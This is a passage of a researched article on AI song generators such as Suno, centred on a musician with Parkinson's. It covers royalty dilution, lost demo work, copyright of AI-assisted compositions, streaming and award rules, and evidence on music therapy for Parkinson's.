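On 23 February 2026, seven musicians and artists' representatives published an open letter against Suno. Hasnath gives its heading as "So no to Suno", apparently by mistake, since The Trichordist has the full text under the title *Say No to Suno*. Three signers are recording artists: Tift Merritt, David Lowery of Cracker and Camper Van Beethoven, and Blake Morgan, who is also president of ECR Music Group. Helienne Lindvall is a songwriter who heads the European Composer and Songwriter Alliance. The others are Ron Gubitz of the Music Artist Coalition, Abby North of North Music Group and Chris Castle of the Artist Rights Institute.

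The signers compare Suno to the thieves who stole crown jewels from the Louvre in 2025, but they call it wonderful that many musicians are embracing "responsible AI as a tool for creation". They oppose the mass distribution of generated tracks, which they say dilutes their royalties and rewards fraudsters. Gubitz likewise said "We're not anti-AI" in Scientific American's *AI music is booming, and the player piano saw it coming*. He wants musicians to know how companies use their work, to be able to refuse, and to get fair pay.

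Smith used a generator as a tool for creation and says he never meant to release its output, a use the signers consider acceptable. But they also tell artists not to trust Suno at all, because it built its business on music it had no permission to use. They would presumably have told him to find another tool. Their complaint is about how Suno made the model, so it applies regardless of what Smith did with his demo.

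The signers also defend "walled gardens" like the one Udio now runs, comparing them to the fences gardeners put up to keep out rabbits and deer. But the restrictions that stop people from flooding Spotify with AI-generated songs also stop a songwriter from taking a demo off the platform.

John Strohm, a Nashville lawyer and former president of Rounder Records, told Nashville Scene that each new upload makes every other stream worth less. This is slightly too simple, because a track that nobody plays takes nothing from the royalty pool. New tracks' share of streams therefore measures the dilution of royalties better than the number of uploads does.

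In January 2025, the French streaming service Deezer was receiving about 10,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, according to StereoNET's *AI music now accounts for half of Deezer uploads*. By April 2026 the number was 75,000. *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (Wendel, 2026) put it at nearly 90,000 in October, more than half of everything Deezer receives on peak days. Yet AI tracks account for only 1 to 3 percent of streams. In 2025, up to 85 percent of those streams were fraudulent, and Deezer doesn't pay for the fraudulent streams it detects.

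For a rough estimate of the loss, suppose that AI tracks get 3 percent of streams and that a musician would earn €1,000 from Deezer without them. If Deezer paid for every stream, the musician would lose €30. If it doesn't pay for the 85 percent of AI streams that are fraudulent, the rest make up about 0.45 percent of all streams, and the musician loses about €5.

The true loss could be higher. "Up to 85 percent" is a maximum, so the share of AI streams that are genuine may be larger than this estimate assumes. Deezer can't count AI tracks it fails to detect, and other services may catch less fraud. Deezer also sells its detection technology to other companies, which gives it a reason to present the problem as serious and its tool as effective.

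Most fraud on Deezer, too, involves music made without AI. Fraudulent plays made up 8 percent of all streams there in 2025, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Artist representatives launch ‘Say No To Suno’ campaign*. Even if AI tracks had 3 percent of streams that year and 85 percent of those were fake, they would account for only about a third of the fraudulent plays.

The forecasts are much worse than the current figures. Wendel cites a study by CISAC, an international body for authors' societies, and the consultancy PMP Strategy, which estimated that nearly 25 percent of creators' revenues would be at risk by 2028. Streaming losses would reach that scale only if far more people chose AI music, or if services were much worse than Deezer at catching fraud. Some AI acts do have real listeners. Michigan Public's *AI music is flooding streaming platforms* (2026) describes Xania Monet,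 an avatar whose songs have reached the Billboard charts. Telisha Jones, a Mississippi poet, writes the lyrics and uses Suno to make the music.

The signers' distinction is harder to apply when an established songwriter releases the generated version. Jack Tempchin, who wrote the Eagles' "Peaceful Easy Feeling", told Lefsetz (*Suno Demos*, 2026) that he made his album *The Magic Mirror* with Suno, mostly by singing into it without an instrument. Smith worked in nearly the same way, but Tempchin released the result on Spotify. A single album is hardly mass distribution, but Deezer would count a fully generated track of his the same way it counts a fraudster's.

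### Lost work

Nashville songwriters sell their songs by sending demos to publishers, who pass them to labels, managers and singers. A December 2025 Verge article, reposted by Digitpatrox as *The future of country music is here, and it's AI*, reported that writers have typically paid $500 to $1,000 for a professional demo by a "track guy", a producer who puts together the backing for a song. The songwriter Patrick Irwin watched a co-writer upload a voice memo of guitar and singing to Suno instead. Thirty seconds later they had two demos with drums, bass, electric guitars and harmonies.

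Maggie Reaves, another Nashville songwriter, writes about 200 songs a year. She used to save up to have demos made at $500 each, and now pays $96 a year for Suno's software. Demos of all 200 songs would have cost her $100,000 a year. She could never have paid that, so studio players have lost only the demos she used to save up for.

Some musicians made a living from demo sessions. Ian Fitchuk, who produced Kacey Musgraves' *Golden Hour*, recalled "a whole world where musicians were making six figures only playing demo scale", the union rate for those sessions. The songwriter Trannie Anderson called AI "the final nail in the coffin" of the demo studios, which implies that they were already in trouble. The guitarist Kenny Greenberg, who has worked in Nashville since the 1970s, agrees that they were. He told Lefsetz that publishers used to hand out deals freely and pay for a band to record demos,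 but no longer do. Greenberg finds some Suno demos cheesy but regards the software as a tool that is here to stay.

Singers are probably losing demo work too. Some songwriters now use AI to put a star's voice on the demo they pitch to that star, which gives them less reason to hire a demo singer. Dustin Lynch's manager confirmed to The Verge that Lynch receives such demos.

The amount of lost income is hard to estimate. The producer A.B. Eastwood says in Nashville Scene's *Making Room for Home Studios* that "there are already people not working as much", particularly mastering engineers, who prepare finished recordings for release. But neither Eastwood nor Fitchuk describes losing income himself, and neither article quotes a demo player who says how much income they have lost. Songwriters are also reluctant to talk. A reporter for WPLN, Nashville's public radio station, kept hearing about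 writers who used AI to change the voices on their demos, but couldn't get anyone to discuss it on the record.

Some firms in Singapore say project budgets have fallen by up to 60 percent as AI becomes common in music and voiceovers, according to CNA's *Singapore music studios feel the squeeze as clients turn to AI-generated content* (2026). This is the best available figure, but it is the worst case among those firms, and their work may have little in common with country demos.

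Suno markets Suno Studio as a way to replace paid players. Scientific American reported that the marketing promises to eliminate "the need to hire session musicians for missing parts".

Generated demos may make the job harder for players who still get hired. In the studio, the country star Kenny Chesney asked Greenberg to copy an instrument on a demo exactly. Greenberg had to explain that it was a Suno demo and that the sound was a blend of guitar and keyboard that no real instrument makes. In RealClearBooks' *A.I. Panic Hits Music City* (2026), a local songwriter describes a touring guitarist whose client sent an AI guitar track as a reference. The guitarist thought perhaps five people in the world could play it that well.

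The same songwriter uploaded one of his rough demos to Suno and combined the two best results. He replaced the AI singer with his own voice but kept the AI instruments. A recording that polished would once have taken a couple of days with a producer, players and engineers and cost him thousands of dollars. He made this one with a $15 subscription.

Whether players lose work depends largely on what happens to the generated audio afterwards:

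| Who used Suno | What they gave it | What happened to the AI audio |
|---|---|---|
| Samuel Smith | A hummed tune and a prompt | Session musicians replaced it |
| The writers of "Say La V" | A finished song | The singer Joe Nichols made a new recording |
| The songwriter in RealClearBooks | A rough demo and lyrics | He sang over the AI instruments |
| Jack Tempchin | His singing, sometimes with guitar | He released it |

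Nichols's single, released in July 2026, resembles Smith's case. According to Saving Country Music's *Joe Nichols Reveals How Nashville Is Using New AI Tools*, three songwriters wrote it without AI and used Suno only for the demo. Nichols first turned it down as "Too pop!" but couldn't stop humming it. He says singers who deny using such tools are lying.

Smith told Hasnath, "AI is not replacing anything for me". That is fair for the finished record, because he hired a full band of Nashville players for it. But by The Verge's figures, a conventional demo of "Horizon" would have paid someone $500 to $1,000. The players on the album almost certainly earned more from it than demo musicians lost, but they weren't necessarily the same people. Smith's band was already at the top of the profession. The Verge calls demo players a "farm team", and if young musicians can't earn a living from demos,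 fewer of them may stay in the profession long enough to play on records like his.

An AI-generated sketch can also bring a musician a job. WOSU (2026) reported that Chrishonna Greene, a therapist and dating coach, used Suno to make a theme song for her podcast, then gave it to Eriq Troi, a musician in Akron, Ohio, to make his own version in the studio. She might never have approached him without the AI version.

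### Lost learning

Ruaidhri Mannion, a composer and producer who teaches at Brunel University of London, told Hasnath that cheap recording software had already opened music-making to more people, and that AI could do the same by helping them explain their ideas. Someone with a convincing demo might feel confident enough to approach an ensemble or an orchestra.

But Mannion also warned that relying too much on the software could deprive musicians of the trial and error, frustration and collaboration they need to develop. He called failure "part of musical discovery".

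Mikey Shulman, Suno's chief executive, sees frustration differently. "It's not really enjoyable to make music now", he said. Afifi-Sabet (2026) called the remark a faux pas in *It's not really enjoyable to make music now*. Suno itself depends on people enjoying making music. *Suno's Mikey Shulman*, a page by Sequoia Capital, one of Suno's investors, presents his argument that creating music is itself the entertainment, more like gaming than listening to Spotify. The page says that 90 percent of Suno's daily users make something.

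Shulman and Mannion could both be right about different people. Months of practising chords do little for someone who wants a funny birthday song by dinner time, but an aspiring songwriter may need them.

Eastwood's account shows how an experienced musician can lose something too. He was halfway through writing a song with collaborators when another producer suggested running it through Suno to hear it as 1990s R&B. Eastwood likes trying other ideas, but he said this "felt like cheating" because the group hadn't yet struggled with the song themselves. In his experience, getting stuck often takes a song in a direction nobody had planned.

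Using a generator teaches people something, but perhaps not music. Jeff Kaiser, a lyricist who plays no instrument, describes in Hypebot's *I Waited 30 Years to Hear My Songs* (2026) how he turned old notebooks into 26 songs. At first he was guessing, and a song took dozens of attempts. Then he found a seven-page guide to writing prompts, and the next song came out right on the first pass. "It wasn't about music," he writes of the guide. "It was about Suno." He did learn to describe a sound more precisely, which would help him talk to a producer. Much of the rest of what he learned, such as which words to put first in a prompt, may be useless with another generator.

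The songwriter in RealClearBooks learned more that he could use elsewhere. Suno suggested a minor chord for the bridge and raising the last chorus by an octave, and he thought he sang better after hearing its arrangement. He already knew enough to recognise a good idea and reject a version with a hideous drum sound.

Smith had played guitar for three decades before his diagnosis, so the software didn't let him skip learning to play. His frustration also differed from the kind Mannion values, because a beginner can practise a chord change until it works, but practice doesn't cure Parkinson's. Smith's demo did lead to working with other musicians, much as Mannion hopes, but it helped that he already knew Rollings and Duncan from his first album. A teenager with an equally good demo and no contacts might upload it without working with anyone.

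### Disability as an argument for AI

Companies like to show what AI can do for ill and disabled musicians. ElevenLabs has publicised Patrick Darling's performances, and Warner's plan for Randy Travis grew out of a discussion about "AI for good". Some disabled artists think such stories make it harder to criticise the industry.

In CDM's *Generative AI should be stopped for the good of autistic people*, an autistic musician objects to generative AI on economic grounds. The writer has no trouble coming up with music ("there's too much melody") but worries about getting paid for it. The writer cites National Autistic Society figures showing that only 22 percent of autistic people have any paid work, compared with more than 80 percent of non-disabled people. The writer expects neurodivergent people to suffer most if AI takes musicians' jobs.

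This doesn't contradict Smith, who needed help making music rather than selling it. The same person could even be in both positions, such as a disabled session player who uses Suno to write songs but loses work because other songwriters use it too.

Art Crime Archive's *Accessibility or Exploitation?*, which is about art in general, accuses AI's defenders of exploiting disabled people's identity while ignoring their opinions. It quotes Daniella Ryan, a disabled writer and artist: "If you TRULY want to make art, you find a way." Smith used almost the same words to explain why he turned to AI. Ryan's point is a good answer to the claim that disabled people can't create without AI, but it is harsh on someone who has just lost their usual way of working.

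Organisations for blind people have taken a more practical interest. David Redmond, writing for the charity Vision Ireland in 2024, used Suno to make silly songs about sight loss and found it "genuinely impressive". For the American Foundation for the Blind, Aaron Preece tested whether people could use Suno with a screen reader, software that reads a page aloud. Headings and shortcuts made it fairly easy to move between songs, but the page sometimes reloaded with no alert that anything had changed. A test for people with tremor would instead need to measure how much typing and clicking 150 attempts take.

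The MIDI Association's *Drake Music* describes Drake Music as a disabled-led British charity that has worked on accessible music technology for more than 20 years, so it would be an obvious organisation to ask about generative AI. Searches turned up no statement from it on the subject, though it may have made one. Its news page, *Accessible Applications*, reports on programmes for early-career and young disabled musicians, which offer the human contact that a song generator can't.

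Very little evidence exists on what disabled musicians as a group think of song generators. A few articles by individuals can show that opinions differ, but not which opinion is more common. Smith, Darling and Travis are also unusual because they had all performed or recorded before they became ill. Someone disabled from birth may have spent years developing a way to play and may not feel that anything needs restoring.

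Smith's case supports a narrower argument than the industry might like, because he only needed software that could turn a hum into an arrangement that other musicians could hear. He did not need it to produce millions of songs a day or put them on streaming services, so a company could serve people like him and still accept strict limits on distribution. Smith himself doesn't treat his experience as proof of the companies' value. He told Hasnath that they should work with health professionals and music therapists and "show us what you can do".

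## Whether the album counts as AI music

"I upload my music; AI does not create my music," Smith told Hasnath. That is true of the tune, but less true of the chords, bass lines and other parts that Suno and Udio added. No court has yet decided who owns a part that a musician learned from an AI demo and then played on a record. Streaming services and awards have simpler rules, because most of them concern only the sound of the finished recording.

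### The hummed tune

A melody is a musical work even if it has no words, chords or notation. In both Britain and the United States, the person who makes it up owns the copyright as soon as it exists in a lasting form, such as a phone recording. The originality requirement is low. A few hummed notes might be too little, but the main melody of a whole track is more than enough. Smith therefore owned the melody of "Horizon" before any software processed it, and still owned it after uploading it.

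### The AI demo

The main official guidance on the demo is the US Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 2* (2025). The Office registers copyrights, but courts can disagree with it. The report starts from the principle that an author must be human. American judges have refused copyright in photographs taken by a monkey and in messages that a book's publishers attributed to spirits.

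The Office concluded that a prompt doesn't make its writer the author of the result, because prompts "essentially function as instructions that convey unprotectible ideas". Someone who asks for a slow waltz with fingerpicked guitar has described a piece that composers would write in many different ways, and the software makes the choices that produce a particular waltz. Universal Music compared such a user to a person who asks a musician friend for a pretty love song in a major key and then claims to have co-written it. The Office also tested a prompt for a cat in a robe smoking a pipe and reading the Sunday newspaper. The software determined the cat's breed, pose and expression, and gave it a human hand.

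Smith's 150 attempts make no difference under this approach, because American copyright protects originality rather than effort, and the Office compares each revised prompt to another roll of the dice. A Christian publishers' association had argued that a user who keeps prompting until the output is right resembles a painter who keeps dabbing at a canvas. The comparison fits Smith better than most users because he checked each result against music already in his head. But he could only accept or reject each result, whereas a painter decides where each dab goes.

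Other countries give more weight to repeated attempts. The Beijing Internet Court ruled in 2023 that a person who had used more than 150 prompts to generate an image and then adjusted the result was its author. Japan's guidelines list the number of attempts among the factors to consider.

Smith has a much better claim to the part of the demo that came from his hum. When people feed their own work into a generator, the Copyright Office accepts that they own whatever part of it remains perceptible in the output. Its example is *Rose Enigma*, which the artist Kris Kashtanova made from a hand-drawn mask with roses and a prompt for a realistic cyborg woman. The registration covers the drawing where it still shows through, but not the lighting, shadows, and lifelike nose and lips that the software added.

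In the demo, then, Smith owns his melody wherever a listener can still hear it, and nobody owns the backing. Musicologize's *Can I Copyright a Song I Made with AI?*, a musicologist's guide, divides ownership the same way when a person writes the words and tune and Suno generates the rest. Generators also tend to change some notes of a tune they receive, and Smith would not own the changed notes.

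A pending lawsuit could move this line. Ankit Sahni photographed a sunset over a building and had software redraw it in the style of Van Gogh's *Starry Night*. The Office refused to register the picture, and Sahni sued in California on 8 May 2026. According to IP & Media Law Updates' *Copyrighting AI and Art* (2026), Sahni has a stronger position than people who used only prompts, because the software worked directly on Sahni's own photograph. Humming a tune and asking for "Americana, dobro and fiddle" is a close musical equivalent. Even if Sahni wins, the court may only tell the Office to reconsider the facts, without declaring the picture protected.

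Jason Allen's case is further along. Allen used more than 600 prompts to make an image with Midjourney, refined it in Photoshop and refused to exclude the AI-generated parts from his copyright claim. He argues that photographers get copyright even when chance plays a role, so AI users should too. The government responds that Allen supplied ideas and Midjourney made the expressive choices. The case was still undecided when Romano Law's *AI-Assisted Art Faces Another Copyright Test* (2026) appeared in July, and no ruling seems to have followed.

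The courts have settled only whether an AI system can be the sole author of a work, which is of little help to Smith. In March 2025 an appeals court in Washington ruled against Stephen Thaler, a computer scientist who had named his AI system as the sole author of a picture. The Supreme Court declined to hear his appeal on 2 March 2026 (Bomboy, 2026, *Supreme Court denies artificial intelligence authorship claim for artwork copyright*). Thaler claimed no human contribution, so the judges didn't have to decide how much would be enough for copyright.

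Smith's editing might give him some further rights in the demo, depending on what he did. The Office accepts that people can own a creative arrangement of AI material, or their own changes to it, but it generally won't register a compilation of only two or three elements. Joining the opening of one attempt to the middle of another would probably be too little. If he cut up a dozen attempts and rebuilt the piece from fragments, he could claim the arrangement but not the fragments.

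### The studio recording

A commercial recording involves two copyrights, one in the composition and one in the recorded performance. The second is straightforward here because people played and sang in a Nashville studio, with Matt Rollings producing. The demo does not affect the rights in their performance.

The passage in the US Copyright Office's report most relevant to the composition is about brainstorming. The Recording Academy, which runs the Grammys, had told the Office that many of its members already use generative AI to develop song ideas. The Office answered that a person who is "referencing, but not incorporating, the output" keeps full copyright in the resulting work. This describes using a demo to show the players that they should aim for something sparse and melancholy. It fits less well if they learn their parts from the demo note for note.

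The same report explains why the Office registered Randy Travis's "Where That Came From", although its lead vocal was made with voice conversion. A lawyer for the applicant told the Office that the software had preserved the cadence, phrasing, articulation and dynamics of James Dupré's performance. The Office accepted that the software was a tool and had not generated the expression. The registration covers the sound recording.

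The Travis single raises few problems of authorship even though anyone who plays it hears AI, because people wrote the song and a person sang every phrase. Authorship is less clear on "Horizon" because software may have chosen some of its notes, although nobody should hear AI on it.

The Office discusses Travis in a section on creators with disabilities. Several people had asked for copyright to cover AI-generated material so that more disabled people could create. The Office replied that the uses they described were assistive and that existing law already protects the results. It applies the same distinction between assistive use and AI-generated material to everyone, so having Parkinson's doesn't strengthen Smith's claim to a chord that Suno generated.

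This is hard on Smith. When he could play, he found the chords himself and would have owned all of a guitar demo. With his hands failing, he got a demo in which he owns the tune and perhaps some of the editing. But an exemption for disabled creators would be difficult to run, since the Office would have to examine applicants' health as well as their songs. Smith could also fix the problem under existing law by telling Rollings which chords he wanted changed, since any new ones would be human choices.

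### Who wrote a part that the players copied?

Players often borrow from demos. If the generator put an eight-bar countermelody (a second tune that answers the first) beneath Smith's melody and Smith liked it, a fiddler could have learned it from the demo and played it on the record. Nobody has reported that this happened.

Ownership matters for a countermelody because a composer who wrote one could stop others from copying it. It would hardly matter if the software had supplied only a run of chords, since nobody owns common progressions. In November 2024 an American appeals court rejected a claim that Ed Sheeran's "Thinking Out Loud" had infringed copyright by using the same four-chord progression and rhythm as Marvin Gaye's "Let's Get It On".

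The fiddler didn't invent this tune, so playing it faithfully creates rights in the performance but not in the tune. If the fiddler reshaped it, as good session players usually do, the new material would be human work, and after enough changes little of the software's version would be left.

Smith could argue that he became the author of the AI output by choosing it. Lawyers call this authorship by adoption and trace it to a 1951 case about engravings. The judges in that case said that if a clap of thunder made an engraver's hand slip and he liked the result, he could keep it and own it. The Copyright Office rejects the theory for AI output, and the analogy is weak because the engraver made the mark with his own hand.

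Smith has a better argument, which is that the countermelody exists only because the software had to fit something around the tune he hummed. Columbia University's Kernochan Center, which studies copyright, told the Copyright Office that a user's own work limits what the software can do with it and so makes a more persuasive case for human authorship. But a great many countermelodies would fit the same tune, and Smith didn't choose the notes of this one. His own work is perceptible only in the melody he hummed.

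On the Office's reading, then, no one owns the eight bars in the United States. Another band could copy them freely, but not Smith's melody or the recording. The rest of the composition would keep its protection, as a film with AI-made special effects does. Anyone registering the piece should disclose the countermelody, because the Office requires this for AI material that is more than trivial. Rimon Law's *How Copyright Office Guidance Applies to Music That Includes AI-Generated Material* counts more than a thousand works registered with such disclosures.

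It would be worse if the model had reproduced a line from a song in its training data, because the writer of that song would own the line and Smith could infringe the copyright without ever having heard the original. This is probably rare, but it could cost him money, whereas if nobody owns the countermelody, he only loses the right to stop other people from using it.

The songwriting blog Notes on Napkins argues that "only for the demo" is misleading if AI wrote any of the melody, because the song is then an AI-assisted composition whoever plays it. This seems right for the countermelody, since replacing a synthetic fiddle with a real one doesn't change who chose the notes. It would be a stretch to say the same of a demo that gave the players only a mood, a tempo and some ordinary chords. Smith hasn't released the demo of "Horizon", so it's unclear which description fits.

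### The British rule on computer-generated works

Unlike US law, section 9(3) of Britain's Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988 covers musical and other works that a computer generates without a human author. The person who undertakes "the arrangements necessary for the creation of the work" counts as the author. Protection lasts 50 years from when the work was made, compared with the composer's life plus 70 years for an ordinary tune.

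It is unclear whether this would help Smith. He wrote the demo's melody, so the demo as a whole has a human author, and a judge might decide that the section doesn't apply. If the judge treated the countermelody as a separate work, the judge would have to decide who made the arrangements for it. That could be Smith, who supplied the tune and the prompt and ran the software, or the company that built the model, Suno or Udio.

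An older case favours the companies. In *Nova Productions v Mazooma* (2006), about an arcade pool game, the High Court held that the author of the images on the screen was the person who designed and programmed the game. It found that the player, whose shots determined each image, had contributed nothing artistic. Smith can answer that he contributed a melody. Another difficulty is that British courts now expect an original work to be its author's own intellectual creation, and it's hard to see how a work with no human author could meet that test.

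Someone probably owns the recording of the demo, even if nobody owns the notes of the backing. British law protects sound recordings separately from the music and doesn't require them to be original.

British courts have also granted shares of songs to players who invented parts for them. The session violinist Bobby Valentino won a share of the Bluebells' "Young at Heart" for his violin part, and in 2009 the House of Lords upheld Matthew Fisher's share of "A Whiter Shade of Pale" for its organ melody. A fiddler who made up the countermelody for "Horizon" might have had a similar claim, but not one who copied it from Suno. An AI demo can therefore deprive a session player of a songwriting credit as well as demo work.

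The government has reviewed section 9(3) twice. It kept the rule after a consultation in 2021, partly because no court had applied it to AI. In December 2024 it opened another consultation on whether to keep, clarify or remove the protection. Removing it would take an Act of Parliament. None appears to have passed, so the section was probably still in force in December 2026.

### Labels, bans and awards

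Streaming services, shops and award organizers have to decide which music to accept and what to tell listeners about the use of AI, and their rules differ. They can make these decisions without knowing who owns a countermelody.

| | Rule | The finished album | The AI demo, if Smith released it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deezer | Labels "fully AI-generated" tracks | No label | Probably a label |
| Spotify | Credits can list AI-generated "vocals, instrumentation, or post-production" | Nothing obvious to list | AI instrumentation |
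| Bandcamp | Bans music made "wholly or in substantial part by AI" | Allowed | Banned |
| Grammys | "A work that contains no human authorship is not eligible" | Eligible | Possibly eligible for composition, not for performance |

Deezer identifies AI music with software that examines the audio. The decoders in song generators leave faint, regular traces in the frequency spectrum, which listeners don't notice but a detector can find. Re-recording a piece with real instruments removes these traces, so Deezer would have no reason to label "Horizon", even if the players had copied every note of the demo. Deezer keeps labeled tracks available but removes them from recommendations.

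Spotify announced in September 2025 that track credits would show AI use, based on information from labels and distributors. Its examples all concern things a listener can hear. But it said the credits were meant to show where and how AI played a role in making a track, and a cautious label could take that to include AI used on a demo. In April 2026, Spotify added a "Verified by Spotify" badge to help listeners find music by human artists, according to ArtistDirect's *Human Musicians Reclaim AI-Generated Hit "Through My Soul"* (2026).

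Bandcamp, where fans buy music directly from artists, adopted its ban in January 2026. It reserves the right to remove music on suspicion alone, so an artist who talks openly about using Suno takes a small risk there. Smith could point to the musicians on the record. The word "substantial" is hard to apply, especially to albums that mix human and generated sound. Kid Rock used Suno for choir and orchestral passages on *Halfway 2 Jesus*, according to IBTimes UK's *Kid Rock Says He Used AI on Upcoming Album 'Halfway 2 Jesus'* (2026). Those passages belong in Spotify's credits as AI instrumentation, but they don't make a song fully AI-generated in Deezer's sense. Whether Bandcamp would allow the songs would depend on how much of each track the passages fill.

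The Recording Academy's 2023 rule is the only one of the four that clearly covers the writing as well as the sound. It requires the human contribution to be "meaningful and more than de minimis" (more than trivial) and relevant to the category. In a performance category, voters would be judging Smith, Lage and the band, so the demo wouldn't matter. In a composition category, Smith's melody should be enough. "Horizon" would have more trouble in an arrangement category, because Smith gave the arranging to the software. It would still qualify if Rollings and the players had worked out a good part of the arrangement themselves, as musicians at that level normally do.

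Rules based on sound can miss AI that shaped the writing. "Through My Soul" is an AI-generated song credited to a fictitious singer, Enlly Blue, and has more than 11 million views on YouTube. The Los Angeles composer Adrian Younge had his band and the vocalist Loren Oden perform it live. An advertising agency has created Played by Humans, a tool that scans recordings for AI fingerprints and gives a stamp to those that pass. A studio version by Younge's band would presumably earn the stamp. The stamp would not distinguish that version from "Horizon", which should also earn it but has a far better claim to human authorship.

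Buyers of Smith's album can learn more from Compass Records' sales page, though none of the four rules clearly required the label to mention AI there.

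## What studies show about Parkinson's, music-making and AI tools

On 21 May 2026, the evening before his album came out, Smith told an audience of researchers, clinicians and music executives about living with Parkinson's. The Berklee Music and Health Institute hosted the event at Power Station, a recording studio in Manhattan. Berklee described its purpose as turning research on music and health into practical support for people with Parkinson's and their families.

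The programme listed Senegal Alfred Mabry, a doctoral candidate in neuroscience at Cornell, as the keynote speaker. The panelists were Alyson Chananie, a speech therapist who directs the choir ParkinSINGS; Vanessa Moran, a music therapist at the company MedRhythms; and Sarah Mulukutla, a neurologist who teaches at Yale. Nobody on the list came from Suno, Udio or any other maker of song generators.

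Smith told Hasnath that he had made something out of his illness and refused to be "defined by this disease". He thinks his experience shows how AI could widen access to creative work, if companies develop it responsibly. Researchers have studied music-making by people with Parkinson's for more than twenty years, but they have mostly tested singing and walking to a beat rather than songwriting. Research on disabled people's use of song generators is much newer.

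### Measuring the benefit

Three recent reviews pool results from many small studies. *Effectiveness and applications of neurologic music therapy in motor and non-motor rehabilitation* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2025) combines ten randomised trials with 529 older adults. In neurologic music therapy, a therapist uses rhythm, singing or instruments to train a particular function, such as walking. *Singing interventions for people living with Parkinson's* (Irons and Sheffield, 2025) covers 23 studies with 540 people, but only three were randomised. *Art-based interventions and non-motor outcomes in Parkinson's disease* (Liu, An and colleagues, 2026) covers all the arts. Of its 22 randomised trials, with 928 people, nine tested dance and only two tested music alone.

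Some trials report results in metres per second and others in questionnaire points, so reviewers convert them to a common scale. They divide the difference between two averages by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individuals vary. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a moderate one and 0.8 a large one. If the scores follow a bell curve, an effect of 0.70 means that the average person in the music group did better than about 76 percent of the comparison group.

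In this table, positive numbers always mean improvement. If the interval includes zero, the studies cannot rule out that the activity had no effect.

| Outcome | Activity | People | Effect | 95% interval |
|---|---|---:|---:|---|
| Walking speed | Neurologic music therapy | Up to 529 | 0.70 | 0.39 to 1.01 |
| Stride length | Neurologic music therapy | Up to 529 | 0.63 | 0.39 to 0.88 |
| Balance | Neurologic music therapy | Up to 529 | 0.35 | 0.04 to 0.66 |
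| Fear of falling | Arts in general | 242 | 0.41 | 0.15 to 0.67 |
| Loudness of a held vowel | Singing | 72 | 0.67 | 0.29 to 1.05 |
| Loudness when talking | Singing | 79 | 0.48 | −0.17 to 1.13 |
| Voice-related quality of life | Singing | 79 | 0.59 | −1.35 to 2.53 |
| Depression | Singing | 163 | 0.16 | −0.01 to 0.42 |
| Anxiety | Singing | 128 | 0.05 | −0.48 to 0.57 |
| Depression | Arts in general | 220 | 0.23 | −0.18 to 0.63 |
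| Overall quality of life | Arts in general | 420 | 0.19 | −0.01 to 0.39 |

The singing results for depression and anxiety compare participants before and after singing. The other rows compare participants with people who had a different treatment or none.

### Walking

The evidence is strongest for walking. In the most common method, rhythmic auditory stimulation, the patient walks in time to a metronome or music with a clear beat. The basal ganglia normally help time repeated movements, and an outside beat can supply some of the timing that the disease disrupts.

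Walking speed is step length multiplied by steps per minute. Li and colleagues found longer strides but no clear change in step rate, so most of the extra speed probably came from longer steps. This is useful because Parkinson's shortens people's steps. The gain in balance is less certain because it was no longer statistically significant when the reviewers tested how much it depended on particular studies.

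In one of the larger trials, by Thaut and colleagues, 60 people aged 62 to 82 walked to folk or classical music with an added beat. According to *Advances in music therapy for neurological rehabilitation*, a 2026 review, they walked faster, took longer steps and were less afraid of falling than people who trained without the beat.

Patients can also supply the beat themselves. In a single session with 23 people, Harrison and colleagues found that steps were more regular when participants sang "Row, Row, Row Your Boat" on their own than when they sang along to a recording. Another group reported that humming in time with their steps helped people walk steadily and turn more smoothly.

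Other forms of group music-making have done less for movement. In *Group-based music intervention in Parkinson's disease*, Pohl, Wressle and colleagues (2020) randomly assigned 26 people to music sessions twice a week for 12 weeks and 20 people to no training. The groups did not differ significantly in balance, thinking or the ability to walk while doing another task.

None of this would have helped Smith much with his guitar, because someone who walks better to a beat can still be unable to fret a chord.

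### Voice

Singing and speaking use the same muscles, so researchers hope singing will strengthen the soft voice that often comes with Parkinson's. Irons and Sheffield found a moderate gain in how loudly people could hold a vowel, but they rated the certainty of the evidence as very low, and only one of the three studies it came from was randomised. They found no clear gain in loudness when people described a picture or their last holiday, which is closer to ordinary conversation.

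ParkinSong, a year-long Australian study with 75 participants, had better results for talking. *Singing-based interventions for motor and non-motor symptoms in Parkinson's disease* (Trinchillo, Suh and colleagues, 2026) reports that weekly singers ended up 5.1 decibels louder than a comparison group that met monthly without singing. That is more than three times the sound power, although a listener would hear it as only about 40 percent louder. The difference could still save someone from repeating a sentence.

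ParkinSong's participants chose whether to sing, so the singers may have been more motivated or had stronger voices from the start. Monthly singers gained 5.7 decibels over the same comparison group, slightly more than weekly singers did. If singing itself caused the whole difference, four times as much singing should probably have helped more.

A later version held over Zoom had worse results. After 12 weeks, the 28 participants were 3.7 decibels quieter when speaking a test sentence loudly, and their anxiety scores had risen slightly. The study had no comparison group, so these changes may simply reflect the disease's progression.

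Singing seems to work best alongside speech therapy. In a randomised trial with 33 people, Mohseni and colleagues compared four weeks of speech therapy, singing or both. All three groups improved, but the combined group reported the greatest reduction in voice problems. Speech therapy alone also has better evidence than singing alone. Researchers have tested one intensive programme, LSVT LOUD, in five randomised trials. It involves 16 hour-long sessions in four weeks, which is hard for people who live far from a trained therapist.

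A singer with Parkinson's who wants to keep a usable voice has good reason to see a speech therapist as well as join a choir. Smith's method depends on a usable voice, because the hum must be clear enough for an AI generator to follow.

### Mood and quality of life

Reviews disagree about whether singing improves mood. Trinchillo and colleagues covered 26 singing studies and wrote that several reported less stress, anxiety and depression. Irons and Sheffield found no significant change in any of the three. The reviews share many of the same studies, but Trinchillo and colleagues list each study's significant results, while Irons and Sheffield average positive and negative results together. An average is the better guide here because small studies that measure a dozen outcomes will often produce one or two significant results by chance.

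Trinchillo and colleagues also give a total of 1,057 patients, which looks too high. The sample sizes they list add up to only about 725, even with carers, spouses and healthy volunteers included, and they count the 75 people in ParkinSong twice.

Irons had led one of the more encouraging studies, in which 95 people in Australia, South Korea and Britain sang weekly for six months. Their anxiety and stress fell significantly, but the study had no comparison group. Irons and Sheffield later included it in their average and still found no clear effect. Given Irons's earlier results, they are unlikely to have been looking for a reason to dismiss singing.

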